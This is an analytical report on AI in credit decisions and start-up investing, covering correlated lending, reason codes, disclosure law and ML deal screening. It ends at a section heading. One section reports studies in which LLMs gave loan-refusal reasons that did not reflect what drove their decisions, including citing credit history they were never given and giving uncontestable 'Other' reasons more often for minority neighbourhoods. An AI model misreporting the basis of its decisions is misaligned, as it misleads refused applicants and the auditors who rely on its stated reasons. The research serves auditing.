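### What regulators have observed

Regulators have good evidence that financial firms share suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. According to *BoE/FCA*, a summary of the survey by the law firm CMS, third parties supplied a third of all uses, and the three most common suppliers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers firms named, 44% of the model providers and 33% of the data providers. The model and data figures are more relevant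 than the cloud figure to whether banks' loan decisions coincide, because two banks can use the same cloud company and still run quite different models.

There is much less evidence that shared AI already drives lending decisions. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* reports little evidence that firms used advanced AI for core decisions such as credit underwriting. One reason was that firms considered such systems too hard to interpret and predict. The finding covers complex deep learning, generative AI and agents in the UK, but not simpler scoring models. In the US, some mortgage lenders were using agents for underwriting by late 2026. The committee expected the risks to increase, potentially rapidly.

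Evidence is lacking partly because there is too little data. A report on monitoring AI by the Financial Stability Board (2025), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, included a case study of firms' reliance on a few critical AI suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board listed market correlations among the problems that are particularly hard to monitor.

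The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warns that relying heavily on a few outside suppliers increases operational risk. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) adds that firms can share a risk even when they use AI for different tasks. For example, an outage at one supplier could stop one bank's underwriting and another's fraud checks.

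Regulators still study herding by AI agents mainly through simulations. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes scenario analysis and simulations at the Bank, including work with other countries on how agents might affect trading. In March, the committee also asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. The risk that a shared model could cause a wave of loan refusals has received less attention.

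### Lenders were already alike

Lenders were already using the same data and similar methods before LLMs. They buy the same credit reports and scores, so a mistake in a report can follow an applicant from one lender to the next. Most new US mortgages also go through Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's software. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote the legal scholars Citron and Pasquale, who wrote after the financial crisis that converging methods of credit assessment "failed spectacularly when macroeconomic conditions changed".

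AI therefore accounts for only part of the difference between 0.24% and 30%. Suppose the five lenders all follow a common score for half of their applicants and decide independently about the other half. About 15% of applicants are then refused by all five. If AI raises the share decided in common to 80%, about 24% are refused by all five. That increase of about nine percentage points is serious but much less than 30.

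AI could also make lenders less alike. One lender might study rent payments while another studies business cash flow, and each could train its own model on its own loans. This is a reasonable answer to worries about hard information, where lenders already had much in common, but a weaker one for soft information. Loan officers at different lenders used to read the same letter from a business owner and reach different conclusions. Those conclusions would vary less if every lender used the same LLM to read the letter.

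### Model diversity

Using models from different vendors may do little to stop lenders making the same mistakes if accurate LLMs from different developers err in similar ways. Using different data would probably help more, since a lender that can see rent payments may recognise a good borrower whom every credit-bureau model misses. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members' concern that shared dependencies could cause correlated operational failures even where the models differ.

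Hedden and Raghavan suggest combining many models into an ensemble. If four lenders' estimates are each typically off by four percentage points, and their errors are independent, the average of the four is typically off by about two. In Hedden and Raghavan's hiring simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an averaged estimate made the best selections. Firms with independent estimates did nearly as well, and firms that shared a single model's estimate did worst.

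An ensemble makes the lenders' shared estimate more accurate, but an applicant it misjudges still cannot turn to another lender, and lenders that follow it will still tighten credit at the same time. Competing lenders would also have to pool their estimates, and Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would always be practical.

Competition may correct some of a shared model's mistakes, because a lender can profit from good applicants whom the model overlooks. But those applicants are hard to find. Nobody sees how refused applicants would have repaid, so the model can keep making the same mistakes.

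Suppose people in a new kind of job have an 8% chance of default, which makes them good customers, and five lenders pool the records of their first 100 such borrowers. There is about a 10% chance that 12 or more default through bad luck. The shared model would then put the group's risk above the 11.8% threshold, and every lender would stop lending to it. If the lenders instead learn separately from 20 borrowers each, any one of them has about a 21% chance of seeing three or more defaults and stopping, but the chance that all five stop is about 0.04%. Hedden and Raghavan prove more generally that when everyone always picks what looks best so far, separate learners are more likely, over a long enough period, to discover the best option than learners who share all their records. They consider this perhaps the strongest objection to monoculture, though they note that even a little experimentation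 can prevent the problem.

### Deliberate random approvals

A lender can experiment by approving a few refused applicants at random. The philosopher Kathleen Creel has proposed that individual firms use randomisation to stop the same people from losing out everywhere, but approving only a few at random would do little to achieve this. If the five lenders with a shared model each approve 1% of the people it refuses, the share refused by all five falls from 30% to 28.5%. Approving 10% at random would lower it to 17.7%, but defaults would cost the lenders much more.

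A lender learns more by approving some refused applicants at random than by approving only those it narrowly refused. Suppose it makes 100 loans to applicants the model gives a 15% chance of default. If the model is right, the lender loses $22,000 on average. If the true rate is 10%, it earns $12,000 on average and has good reason to approve similar people in future. Approving only narrowly refused applicants would cost less, but the lender would learn nothing about people the model rates as much riskier.

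The lender that runs the lottery pays for the defaults, while competitors can see the new repayment records at the credit bureau and start lending to the same people. Each lender would therefore prefer another lender to run it. Defaults also harm borrowers, so a lender should keep these loans small and avoid offering them to people who clearly cannot afford the payments.

Hedden and Raghavan question the argument that fairness requires a lottery. Equal chances make sense when people have equal claims, but some applicants are more likely to repay than others. Their objection is weaker for applicants whom the model can barely tell apart.

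Random approvals would not stop lenders from tightening together in a recession. Regulators can already address part of that problem with the countercyclical capital buffer, which requires banks to hold extra capital in normal times. Regulators can lower the requirement in a crisis so that banks can absorb losses without cutting credit unnecessarily. The Bank of England kept the UK buffer at 2% in March 2026. Lowering it helps banks that want to lend but are short of capital, but a bank with plenty of capital will still refuse an applicant if its model predicts a loss on the loan.

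## Whether refused applicants can learn and contest the reasons

If a lender refuses someone because their record wrongly shows a missed payment, the applicant can correct the mistake only after learning that it counted against them. Applicants with accurate records also need the reasons, to know whether paying off a card or waiting a year would change the decision.

### Four ways a decision can be opaque

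Some lenders could explain a refusal in a sentence but keep their criteria secret, often to protect a trade secret or to stop applicants from gaming the rule. A law that requires disclosure can solve this.

Disclosing a scoring model helps applicants less when the model is too complex to follow. If a lender published every branch of a model made of a thousand decision trees, an applicant would still not know which facts mattered most. Somebody has to summarise the calculation, and there are several reasonable ways to do it.

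An LLM can give a refused applicant a clear, convincing reason that had little to do with its decision.

Some people never learn that anyone assessed them. If a lender's agent ranks 1,000 possible borrowers and contacts 50, the other 950 get neither a refusal nor a reason. The same happens to founders whom an investor's software ranks too low. US rules on credit notices apply when a lender refuses a request, closes an account or worsens its terms, as Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They therefore don't cover people whom an agent passed over. The CFPB issued a circular in 2024 about digital intermediaries that steer consumers, but Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules* (2025) lists it as withdrawn.

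### How a scoring model produces reasons

A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "too much card debt", that a lender gives with a refusal. Nair and colleagues, who worked at the bank Wells Fargo, choose the reasons by comparing the applicant with a baseline applicant whom the lender would approve. They divide the gap between the two applicants' scores among the model's inputs. In a model that adds up points, each input contributes b(x − a) to that gap, where b is the number of points per unit, x is the applicant's value and a is the baseline value.

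Suppose a model starts everyone at 700 points and approves anyone who reaches 590. One applicant scores 560. The table compares her with the average approved applicant (702) and the average applicant who only just passed (599). An inquiry is a lender's request to see someone's credit report.

| Input | Points | Applicant | Average approved | Contribution | Just passed | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
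| Share of card limit used | −1 per percentage point | 80% | 30% | −50 | 85% | +5 |
| Missed payments in past year | −40 each | 1 | 0 | −40 | 0 | −40 |
| Age of oldest account | +4 per year | 3 years | 10 years | −28 | 2 years | +4 |
| Inquiries in past year | −8 each | 4 | 1 | −24 | 3 | −8 |
| Total | | | | −142 | | −39 |

Both comparisons explain the same score correctly, but they give different reasons for the refusal. If the lender reports the two largest negative contributions, the first comparison gives card debt and the missed payment. The second gives the missed payment and the inquiries, and counts her card debt slightly in her favour.

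Many models do more than add up points. Suppose the model also deducts 30 points from anyone who has missed a payment and uses more than 75% of their card limit. If the lender starts from the average approved applicant and changes one input at a time, it will attribute the 30 points to whichever of these two inputs it changes second. Nair and colleagues average over every possible order, so each of the two gets 15 points. This method, Baseline Shapley, adapts the economist Lloyd Shapley's way of dividing the gains from a joint project. A model with K inputs needs 2^K calculations, or about a million for 20 inputs, which a computer can manage.

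### Baselines and correlated inputs

The baseline also affects the reasons given in more realistic models. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Choosing the 50 most similar people instead of a random 50 changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Removing the model's errors, by replacing it with the true risk formula, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

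In one case, chosen because the change was unusually large, the leading reason for refusal switched from a serious missed payment to card debt. The similar applicants who passed had all missed payments too, so missed payments explained less of the gap between them and the refused applicant.

US rules allow more than one baseline for identifying why an applicant was refused. The official interpretations of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, describe comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants. Two lenders with the same model could therefore give the same person different reasons and both follow the rules. People who just passed are the better baseline for showing an applicant why she fell short, because she only needs to reach the passing score, not match the average applicant.

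Correlated inputs can keep a reason off the notice. Suppose the lender replaces the missed-payment input with two inputs, one that subtracts 20 points for a missed payment in the past 12 months and one that subtracts 20 for a missed payment in the past 24 months. The applicant's missed payment triggers both, so her score stays at 560. But compared with the average approved applicant, the missed payment now appears as two contributions of −20, each smaller than the contributions of her short credit history and her inquiries. A notice that lists two reasons would leave it out. If the missed payment was an error in her credit report, she would not learn that correcting it would raise her score to 600 and get her the loan.

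Nair and colleagues deal with this by pooling related inputs. In their example, inquiries over 12 months explained 31% of one applicant's gap and inquiries over 24 months explained 6%, although the two inputs were highly correlated. Together they explained 36%. Pooling also avoids comparisons with impossible records, such as one whose card balance and limit do not match the share of the limit used. But as Sudjianto and Burakov point out, the lender cannot tell from a pooled contribution whether to name the high balance or the low limit in the notice.

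### Whether an LLM's reasons are the real ones

Researchers can check an LLM's explanation the way they test for racial bias, by changing one detail in a file. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) did this with seven LLMs and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They looked for details that affected a model's decisions but that the model seldom cited as a reason.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than others. When religion changed the decision, the model cited it only 12.4% of the time. For two applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. Five of the models tested favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, and two favoured applications written in a formal tone by 3.3 to 4.4 points.

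These effects are small, so the details changed the outcome of few applications. The edits may have changed more than the researchers intended. The effects also run in the opposite direction to the bias against Black applicants that Bowen and colleagues found. But an applicant whose refusal depended on such a detail would be told only about her debts, and might spend months paying them down for nothing.

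An LLM can also give a reason for which it has no evidence. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) gave four small open models 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused. They submitted each application twice, once with its actual neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and once with a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income. The prompt contained no credit history, yet a finance-trained version of Llama cited it as a reason for refusal. Among the Georgia applications that this model refused both times, it cited credit history for 52.6% when the neighbourhood was mostly Black and 45.9% when it was mostly white.

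Another model, Mistral, refused the two versions about equally often but gave "Other" as a reason, which an applicant cannot correct or dispute, much more often in minority neighbourhoods. In New York, the figures were 51.3% for mostly Hispanic areas and 7.7% for the comparison version. Telling the models to obey fair-lending law made the disparity more common. They gave "Other" significantly more often for minority neighbourhoods in 35 of 60 combinations of model, state and ethnic group with the instruction, up from 20 without it.

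Lenders would probably use much larger models than these. The researchers also used a prompt format that most of the models were not trained on, and leaving out credit history may have encouraged guessing. The results support auditing the reasons an LLM gives as well as its approvals, but they are not an estimate of how often a lender's agent invents reasons.

Small models also seem poor at describing how they use financial data in general. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, asked four of them whether each input would push a prediction up, down or neither way, then measured its actual effect. The models' average scores ranged from 25% to 57%, compared with 33% for guessing. Because the question was about inputs in general, a wrong answer does not prove that the model would explain a particular refusal wrongly. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*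 found a similar mismatch between stated and measured effects on LendingClub loans, but it is by the same group, so it adds little independent support.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable to LLMs. It finds that reading a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. This is compatible with the other results, because an explanation that correctly mentions debt will help predict most loan decisions even if it omits religion, which changes the outcome of a few. But each applicant needs the reasons for her own refusal, so explanations that are informative on average are not good enough for a notice.

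A lender can avoid much of this problem by letting a scoring model decide and using an LLM only to put the computed reasons into words. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a refusal letter from a credit model's output. The letter gave the estimated risk as 70%, against a limit of 25%. It gave the length of the loan as the main reason for refusal. The applicant wanted 48 months, while approved applicants averaged around 18. The lender can check each of these figures against the scoring model.

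### Advice on what to change

The applicant with 560 points needs 30 more to be approved. If her card limit is $10,000, paying off $3,000 would cut the share she uses from 80% to 50% and bring her to 590. The lender could tell her that it would have approved her if her card debt had been $3,000 lower. Researchers call such a statement a counterfactual explanation.

Counterfactual advice, which tells applicants what change would get them approved, can address something other than the main reason for refusal. The applicant's missed payment counted most against her, but if it is accurate, she can only wait for it to drop out of the calculation. Her card debt did not count against her when she was compared with people who narrowly passed, yet paying it down is still a quick way to get approved.

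The advice assumes that nothing else changes. If she applies for a loan elsewhere to pay off the card, the new inquiry lowers her score by 8 points and she is refused again with a score of 582. The lender might also raise its threshold or retrain its model before she reapplies.

Advice based on the score can also fail when the lender has separate rules. If a lender refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than a year, an applicant who started their job last month will not get the loan by paying off a credit card.

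Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, had 20 LLMs explain refusals under rules for public benefits and computer access. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify them. An LLM correctly told them about the assets, but if they only reduced their assets, they would be refused again because of the home.

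When several reasons for refusal applied, addressing only one correct reason almost never led to approval in six of the seven rule systems. The leading commercial models cited enough reasons in 92% to 99% of these refusals that some change addressing them would lead to approval, while the weakest model did so in 23%. Asking for every rule behind the refusal helped all the open models that had room to improve. The study did not test credit decisions, but lenders' knockout rules can overlap in the same way.

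Checking that a stated reason is true would not catch this mistake. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests can give conflicting results about which of two explanations is more accurate. One test checks whether the facts in the explanation are enough to support the decision, and another checks whether the decision depends on them. The family's assets pass the first test because they are enough to justify a refusal, but they fail the second because the family would be refused even without them.

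A lender should therefore run the changed application through its whole system before giving advice, especially if an LLM suggested the change. This check takes little effort. Arcuschin and colleagues cite work by Mayne and co-authors in which LLMs were asked for the smallest change that would alter their answer, and often proposed one that was larger than necessary or too small to work.

### What US lenders have to disclose

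A US lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, these must be the principal reasons and must relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored. Saying that she did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. A lender would have trouble defending a notice that gave only "Other" as the reason, or one that cited a credit history its model never used. But the lender need not state in the notice how much lower her debt would have to be for approval.

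The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), on complex algorithms, stated that creditors using AI still had to provide the required reasons, according to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*. The bureau withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with 66 other documents, including a 2023 circular on the sample forms that lenders use for their notices. The bureau believed that even lawful guidance should be reissued only if it was needed to reduce the compliance burden.

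The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, and neither exempts a lender because its model is complicated. But it removed a clear official statement that applicants could cite, though NCLC (2025) explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. Agarwal and colleagues note that Regulation B was written for notices that lenders compose themselves. They ask whether a reason drafted by an LLM should have to be traceable to a fact in the application. This requirement would rule out the unsupported references to credit history in their experiment.

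### What the EU Court of Justice requires

EU law entitles applicants to a fuller explanation, but they have to request it. In the leading case, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided it.

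The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out what such information must contain in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, clearly enough for her to understand and challenge the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient, which is close to counterfactual advice.

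The company does not have to publish its algorithm. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

A lender cannot avoid these rules simply by buying its scores from another company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* describes the court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The company that produces the score can therefore owe the applicant an explanation.

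A lender that lets an LLM make credit decisions by itself would find it hard to satisfy the ruling, because it would have to know which principles the model actually applied. The model's own explanation is weak evidence of that.

### Whether applicants game disclosed criteria

Lenders have a serious argument for keeping their criteria secret. If a lender revealed that it favoured people who made many phone calls, applicants would make pointless calls and the number of calls would stop predicting repayment.

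*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested how a model's performance changes when people learn how it works. The experiment involved 1,557 people in Kenya, where some lenders set credit limits using data from borrowers' phones. The researchers built a similar app that paid people based on what a model predicted about them from their phone use. For example, some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the model predicted that they had a high income. When participants learned how the model worked, the performance of standard models fell by 23% on average.

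The researchers also designed a model that allowed for manipulation. Suppose a person earns b shillings for each extra call, and m extra calls cost them ½cm² in money and trouble, where c varies from person to person. They will make b/c extra calls. If b is 10, someone with a c of 2 makes five extra calls and someone with a c of 10 makes one. If everyone made the same number of extra calls, a lender could subtract them, so the harm comes from differences between people.

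The researchers estimated how hard particular habits were to manipulate by paying randomly chosen participants to change them. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple measures were easier than complex ones. A model that accounted for these differences lost only about 8% of its performance when participants knew how it worked.

Disclosure therefore does encourage gaming, but a lender can reduce it and still tell applicants why they were refused. Gaming is probably less of a problem in ordinary credit decisions than in the experiment, because a payment history is harder to change than phone habits, and a refusal notice with two reasons reveals much less than the model itself. But the participants were competing for small rewards, and people might try harder to get a large loan. The models also predicted traits such as income and intelligence, so the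 experiment did not measure the effect on defaults.

Some changes in behaviour are good for both the applicant and the lender. An applicant who pays off $3,000 of card debt raises her score and also owes less. Björkegren and colleagues mention a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons for saving money in digital accounts. Some of these people may have been gaming the lender's rule, but they still had savings.

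Keeping scoring criteria secret may also protect lenders less as more borrowers use agents, which can discover what raises a score even if the lender does not know. For example, a lender that found its model scored formal writing higher would be safer correcting this than trying to keep it secret.

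## How far the evidence carries over to investing in start-ups

A lender can learn most of what it needs to know from default rates and AUC, because good loans are all worth roughly the same. These measures are much less useful to a start-up investor, because one company can be worth more than the rest of the portfolio combined.

In a hypothetical group of 100 start-ups that each cost 1 to fund, one returns 100, nine return 3 each and the other 90 return nothing. Funding all of them returns 1.27 times the money. A screen that picks 20, including all nine that return 3 but not the one that returns 100, has a 45% hit rate and returns 1.35 times the money. If its 20 picks instead include the one that returns 100 and only one of the nine, its hit rate falls to 10% but it returns 5.15 times the money.

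In lending, wrongly approving a loan costs more than wrongly rejecting one. In the start-up case, backing a failure costs 1 and missing the outlier costs 99. An algorithm could be excellent at spotting failures, as many scoring models are, and still make poor investments if it tends to reject the outlier too.

### Few cases and slow results

Venture capital (VC) firms raise money from pension funds, universities and other backers, and use it to buy shares in young companies. Lyonnet and Stern (2025), in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices*, cite a survey in which the average firm considered 200 companies and invested in four. If those figures cover one year, the average firm would take seven and a half years to make 30 investments.

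Thirty investments are too few to show much about a firm's skill. If 1% of start-ups are outliers, a firm that picks at random has a 26% chance of finding at least one among 30. A firm that is twice as good at finding them has a 45% chance, so it would still find none more than half the time. Results also take longer to appear than in lending. In data from PitchBook, which tracks private companies, companies took an average of 6.6 years to get from their first funding round to an exit, when investors can sell because another company buys the start-up or it lists on a stock exchange. The car lender in the randomized experiment could see most of its defaults within about two years.

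*Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) studied more than 100,000 people at US firms and found that 5% of venture capitalists generated 90% of investment profits. Some of this concentration may reflect rare talent, but chance can also concentrate profits. If five investors divided the 100 start-ups above at random, the one who got the outlier would make practically all the profit.

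There is some direct evidence that investors struggle to rank the companies they fund. Kerr and co-authors reported in 2014 that one successful firm's scores for its deals, recorded when it invested, were unrelated to how the deals turned out. The finding covers only companies the firm chose to fund, so it doesn't show that the firm was bad at rejecting weak ones.

### Investors who change the result

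A venture capitalist often helps a start-up hire managers, introduces it to customers and persuades other investors to join its next round. A start-up that an investor turned down may have failed because it lacked this help, so its failure is weak evidence that the decision was right.

A model trained on past deals to predict which companies raised more money or reached an exit partly learns which companies investors liked. The problem of selective labels is also worse than in lending. A lender at least knows what a rejected loan would have earned if repaid in full, but nobody knows what an investor would have paid for a share in a start-up that never sold any.

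Founders also choose their investors. A lender can usually assume that an approved applicant wants the loan, but the best start-ups may have several offers or may not want outside investors at all. Even if an algorithm picks these start-ups from a database, an investor using it might not have been able to buy the shares.

### Predictable mistakes by venture capitalists

Lyonnet and Stern partly avoided this problem by using French government data on 121,936 new companies, nearly all without venture capital. Tax files recorded each company's revenue, regardless of who had funded it. They trained a model on companies founded in 1998, 2002 and 2006 to predict revenue five years after founding, using over 100 facts about the founder and the business that an investor could learn when first looking at the company. They then tested it on 37,353 companies founded in 2010, of which 120 had venture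 capital.

The model's predictions matched the investors' choices to a fair extent. The median venture-backed company ranked at the 83rd percentile for its predicted chance of an exit. But the 120 companies selected by the model had much higher average log revenue than the investors' 120 (6.05 against 2.82). Fewer of the model's picks failed, and more of the survivors became top performers.

The average logarithm of returns is an awkward measure for this purpose because it shrinks outliers. If 1 is added to each return so that zero has a logarithm, the 100 start-ups above average 0.62 under the first screen and 0.30 under the second. The first screen scores about twice as high, even though the second earns nearly four times as much.

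The researchers therefore also estimated each company's multiple on invested capital, which is the value of an investor's stake at exit divided by what it cost. Suppose a company has revenue of €4 million and similar companies sell for five times revenue, so it is valued at €20 million. If an investor paid €500,000 for a 20% stake and later funding rounds diluted it to 5%, the stake is worth €1 million and the multiple is 2.

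On this measure, investing only in the top 1% of the model's ranking would have nearly tripled the investors' average multiple. When the model was limited to companies in the same industries and places as the investors' own, the gain fell to 50%. The second figure is more useful because a fund that specialises in Paris software companies could not have invested in every company the model ranked highly.

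Among companies that investors did fund, dropping the 10% that the model ranked lowest raised the average multiple by 9%, close to the 11% maximum possible if those companies had all been worthless. Dropping the bottom half raised it by 40%, but that half had still produced 30% of the portfolio's value, assuming equal stakes. The model was therefore very good at identifying the worst companies but much less reliable about the rest.

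These multiples are estimates rather than returns that anybody earned, because the researchers had no deal prices for the companies in their sample and used typical French terms. Their conclusion holds unless the investors would have had to accept unusually bad terms for the model's picks, worse than about 92% of deals, or got unusually good terms on their own picks. Revenue is a reasonable stand-in for value, since half of the companies in the top 1% by revenue were above the 96th percentile by exit price. But when the researchers trained a model to predict exits, the outcome closest to what investors are paid for, it found only as many as the investors had. That tie may overstate the investors' skill at picking companies, because they also push their companies towards exits.

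American evidence points the same way. Diag Davenport, then at Princeton, studied 16,054 companies that had been through leading accelerators, which are training programmes for start-ups. According to Chicago Booth Review's *How Startup Investors Could Back More Winners* (2022), up to half of the investments in them were predictably bad. This means that the model, using information available at the time, predicted they would earn less than an ordinary alternative such as a stock-market fund, not that they were certain to fail.

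Davenport put the cost at about $900 million on $9 billion of investments. LeCompte, in *Machines Smarter than Expert Investors?*, adds that the model was trained on data from 2009 to 2013 and picked deals from 2014 to 2016, and that the gain is before fees and costs. Replacing the bad half of the deals added only about 10%, as one would expect if a few of the other deals produced most of the value. Returns in the later years also depend partly on valuations of companies that had not yet been sold.

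In *Venture Selection Via Machine Learning*, Bissoto (2024) reports that investing in a model's picks put 55% more money into successful start-ups and 52% less into failures than an average investor of similar size did. These figures don't measure how large the successes were. Bissoto also found signs that start-up outcomes had become less predictable in recent years, possibly because some investors already use such models and have bid up the prices of the companies the models pick.

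### An algorithm against business angels

Business angels are people who invest their own money in young companies. *It’s a Peoples Game, Isn’t It?!* (Blohm, Antretter and colleagues, 2020) compared 255 angels on a large European investment platform with an algorithm. The angels had funded 51 of the 623 start-ups invited to pitch. The researchers trained the algorithm on the other 572 to predict how long a company would survive, then had it build portfolios from the 51 funded start-ups by picking those least likely to close.

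The algorithm's portfolios returned an average of 7.26% a year, and the angels' returned 2.56%. Over five years, €10,000 would grow to about €14,200 at the first rate and €11,300 at the second. The algorithm achieved this even though its predictions were weak. Given two start-ups, it correctly picked the one that would survive longer only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Angel investors with above-average experience earned 5.2% a year, compared with 0.3% for the rest. Experienced angels who also scored low on three biases (a preference for local companies, overconfidence and fear of losses) earned 22.75%, three times the algorithm's return.

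This is the best-known evidence that expert investors can beat a machine, but it is fragile because the researchers inferred the angels' biases from the same portfolios whose returns they were explaining. For example, they counted angels who held more mature companies as afraid of losses. If the younger companies on the platform happened to do well in those years, the angels who held them would appear both unbiased and successful. An investor could not have used this method to find the good angels in advance.

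The comparison with the algorithm also has weaknesses. Every portfolio came from the same 51 companies, so drawing thousands of portfolios makes the result look more certain than it is. Most of the returns were estimates, which the platform updated twice a year. The algorithm chose only among companies that at least some angels had already picked from the 623 pitches, so the test shows that it could improve on their shortlist but does not show that it could replace them. A further check on all 623 pitches favoured the algorithm, but the companies that nobody had funded had no observable returns.

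### Companies like past ones

Predicting survival is a sensible goal for a lender, but an investor who pursues it risks ending up with the first of the two screens above, which picks many modest winners and no outlier.

In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli found a similar pattern among VC firms that adopted machine learning and related tools. These firms shifted towards start-ups whose businesses resembled earlier ones and became better at avoiding failures within that group, but they also became less likely to back a rare major success. Bonelli measured resemblance by comparing the text of each start-up's business description with those of earlier start-ups in its industry. In an interview for HEC Paris' *How AI Skews VC Funding Away From Breakthroughs* (2025), he defined breakthroughs as companies that listed on a stock exchange or obtained highly cited patents.

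A model can learn what a good food-delivery company looks like from 200 examples, but it has no examples to learn from when a company is the first of its kind. Some of the largest returns come from such companies.

Investment firms that adopt AI may differ from other firms in many ways, so Bonelli looked for something outside the firms' control that led some of them to adopt it. When Amazon began renting out computing power, starting a web company became much cheaper, and investors in some industries had far more start-ups to sort through. That gave them a reason to automate their screening. The test assumes that cheap computing changed these firms' choices only by leading them to adopt AI. But it may also have changed them directly, since investors can make more, smaller investments when each start-up needs less money.

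ECGI's *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* reports more encouraging results. Data-driven firms did better on deals outside their usual networks than on deals inside them, and better than traditional firms did outside theirs. A disproportionately large number of these out-of-network deals succeeded. After a data-driven firm first invested in a region with little venture capital, VC activity there rose by roughly 10% to 30%.

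The two findings are compatible if software helps investors look in new places but still favours familiar business models there. A firm could try to keep the first effect and limit the second by using the software to find companies and discard clear failures, while reserving some money for companies unlike any in its data. The reserve would need to fund more than a few of these companies, because if one in a pool of 100 is an outlier, five chosen at random have only a 5% chance of including it.

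These tools were mostly scoring models trained on past start-ups. An LLM can reason about a business it has never seen, so it may not share their preference for familiar kinds of business, though this is difficult to test.

### Models that already know who succeeded

If an LLM is asked to judge a 2009 pitch for an app that summons a car, it may recognise Uber and appear to predict a success that was described in its training data. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that information about the outcome has slipped into the test.

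Leakage can distort a start-up test badly because so much of the return depends on one company. A model with no skill that recognised the outlier among the 100 start-ups, and picked it along with 19 others at random, would return about 5.3 times the money invested, compared with an expected 1.27 times for picking all 20 at random. Recognising that one company would therefore make the model look like an exceptional investor. In a lending test with 2,000 borrowers, recognising one of them would hardly change the result.

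Deleting founders' names may not be enough, because their degrees, employers and dates can still identify them. *VCBench* (2025) tries to solve this with 9,000 founder profiles stripped of identifying details. In re-identification tests, these changes cut the risk by more than 90%. In the market as a whole, 1.9% of founders succeeded by the benchmark's definition. The success rate was 1.7 times as high for founders picked by the accelerator Y Combinator, 2.9 times as high for those picked by leading VC firms, and more than six times as high for those picked by DeepSeek-V3. Most of the nine LLMs tested beat the human benchmarks.

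These results are impressive for models that are now old, but they probably overstate the models' ability. The founders who remain recognisable are likely to be the most famous, who are also the successful ones. The score is again a hit rate, so a company worth 100 times its cost counts the same as one that barely qualifies. The human investors also had to find these founders and persuade them to sell shares, while the LLMs only had to pick them from a list.

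Ordinary scoring models can suffer from leakage too. Blohm and colleagues guarded against it by using only what founders had done before starting the company and what the company had tweeted in its first year. But they collected the data in June 2018, when some of the companies had already closed. If closed companies tended to delete their accounts, the algorithm could have used missing tweets to identify companies that had closed.

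The clean way to test AI forecasters is to ask them questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Metaculus, a forecasting website, does this by having them compete against people. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best bots, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 the gap had been 20 points.

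Leakage cannot explain that result, which is good evidence that AI systems can weigh information about uncertain events roughly as well as skilled people can. The finding applies only partly to start-ups. Forecasting questions resolve within months, so developers can quickly learn what works, whereas a start-up takes years. Forecasting contests also reward accurate probabilities across many questions, while an investor needs to tell one start-up from another. A forecaster who gave each of the 100 start-ups a 1% chance of being the outlier would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an investor choose between them. Finally, an investment may decide whether a company survives, whereas forecasting an election doesn't change who wins it.

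A fair test would be to have an LLM rank this year's start-ups, keep the ranking sealed until 2033, and then compare it with how the companies did. By then the model would be long obsolete. A faster test could check whether the companies it ranked highly had reached early milestones, such as paying customers, but it would undervalue companies that start slowly and later become large.

### What venture firms let software decide

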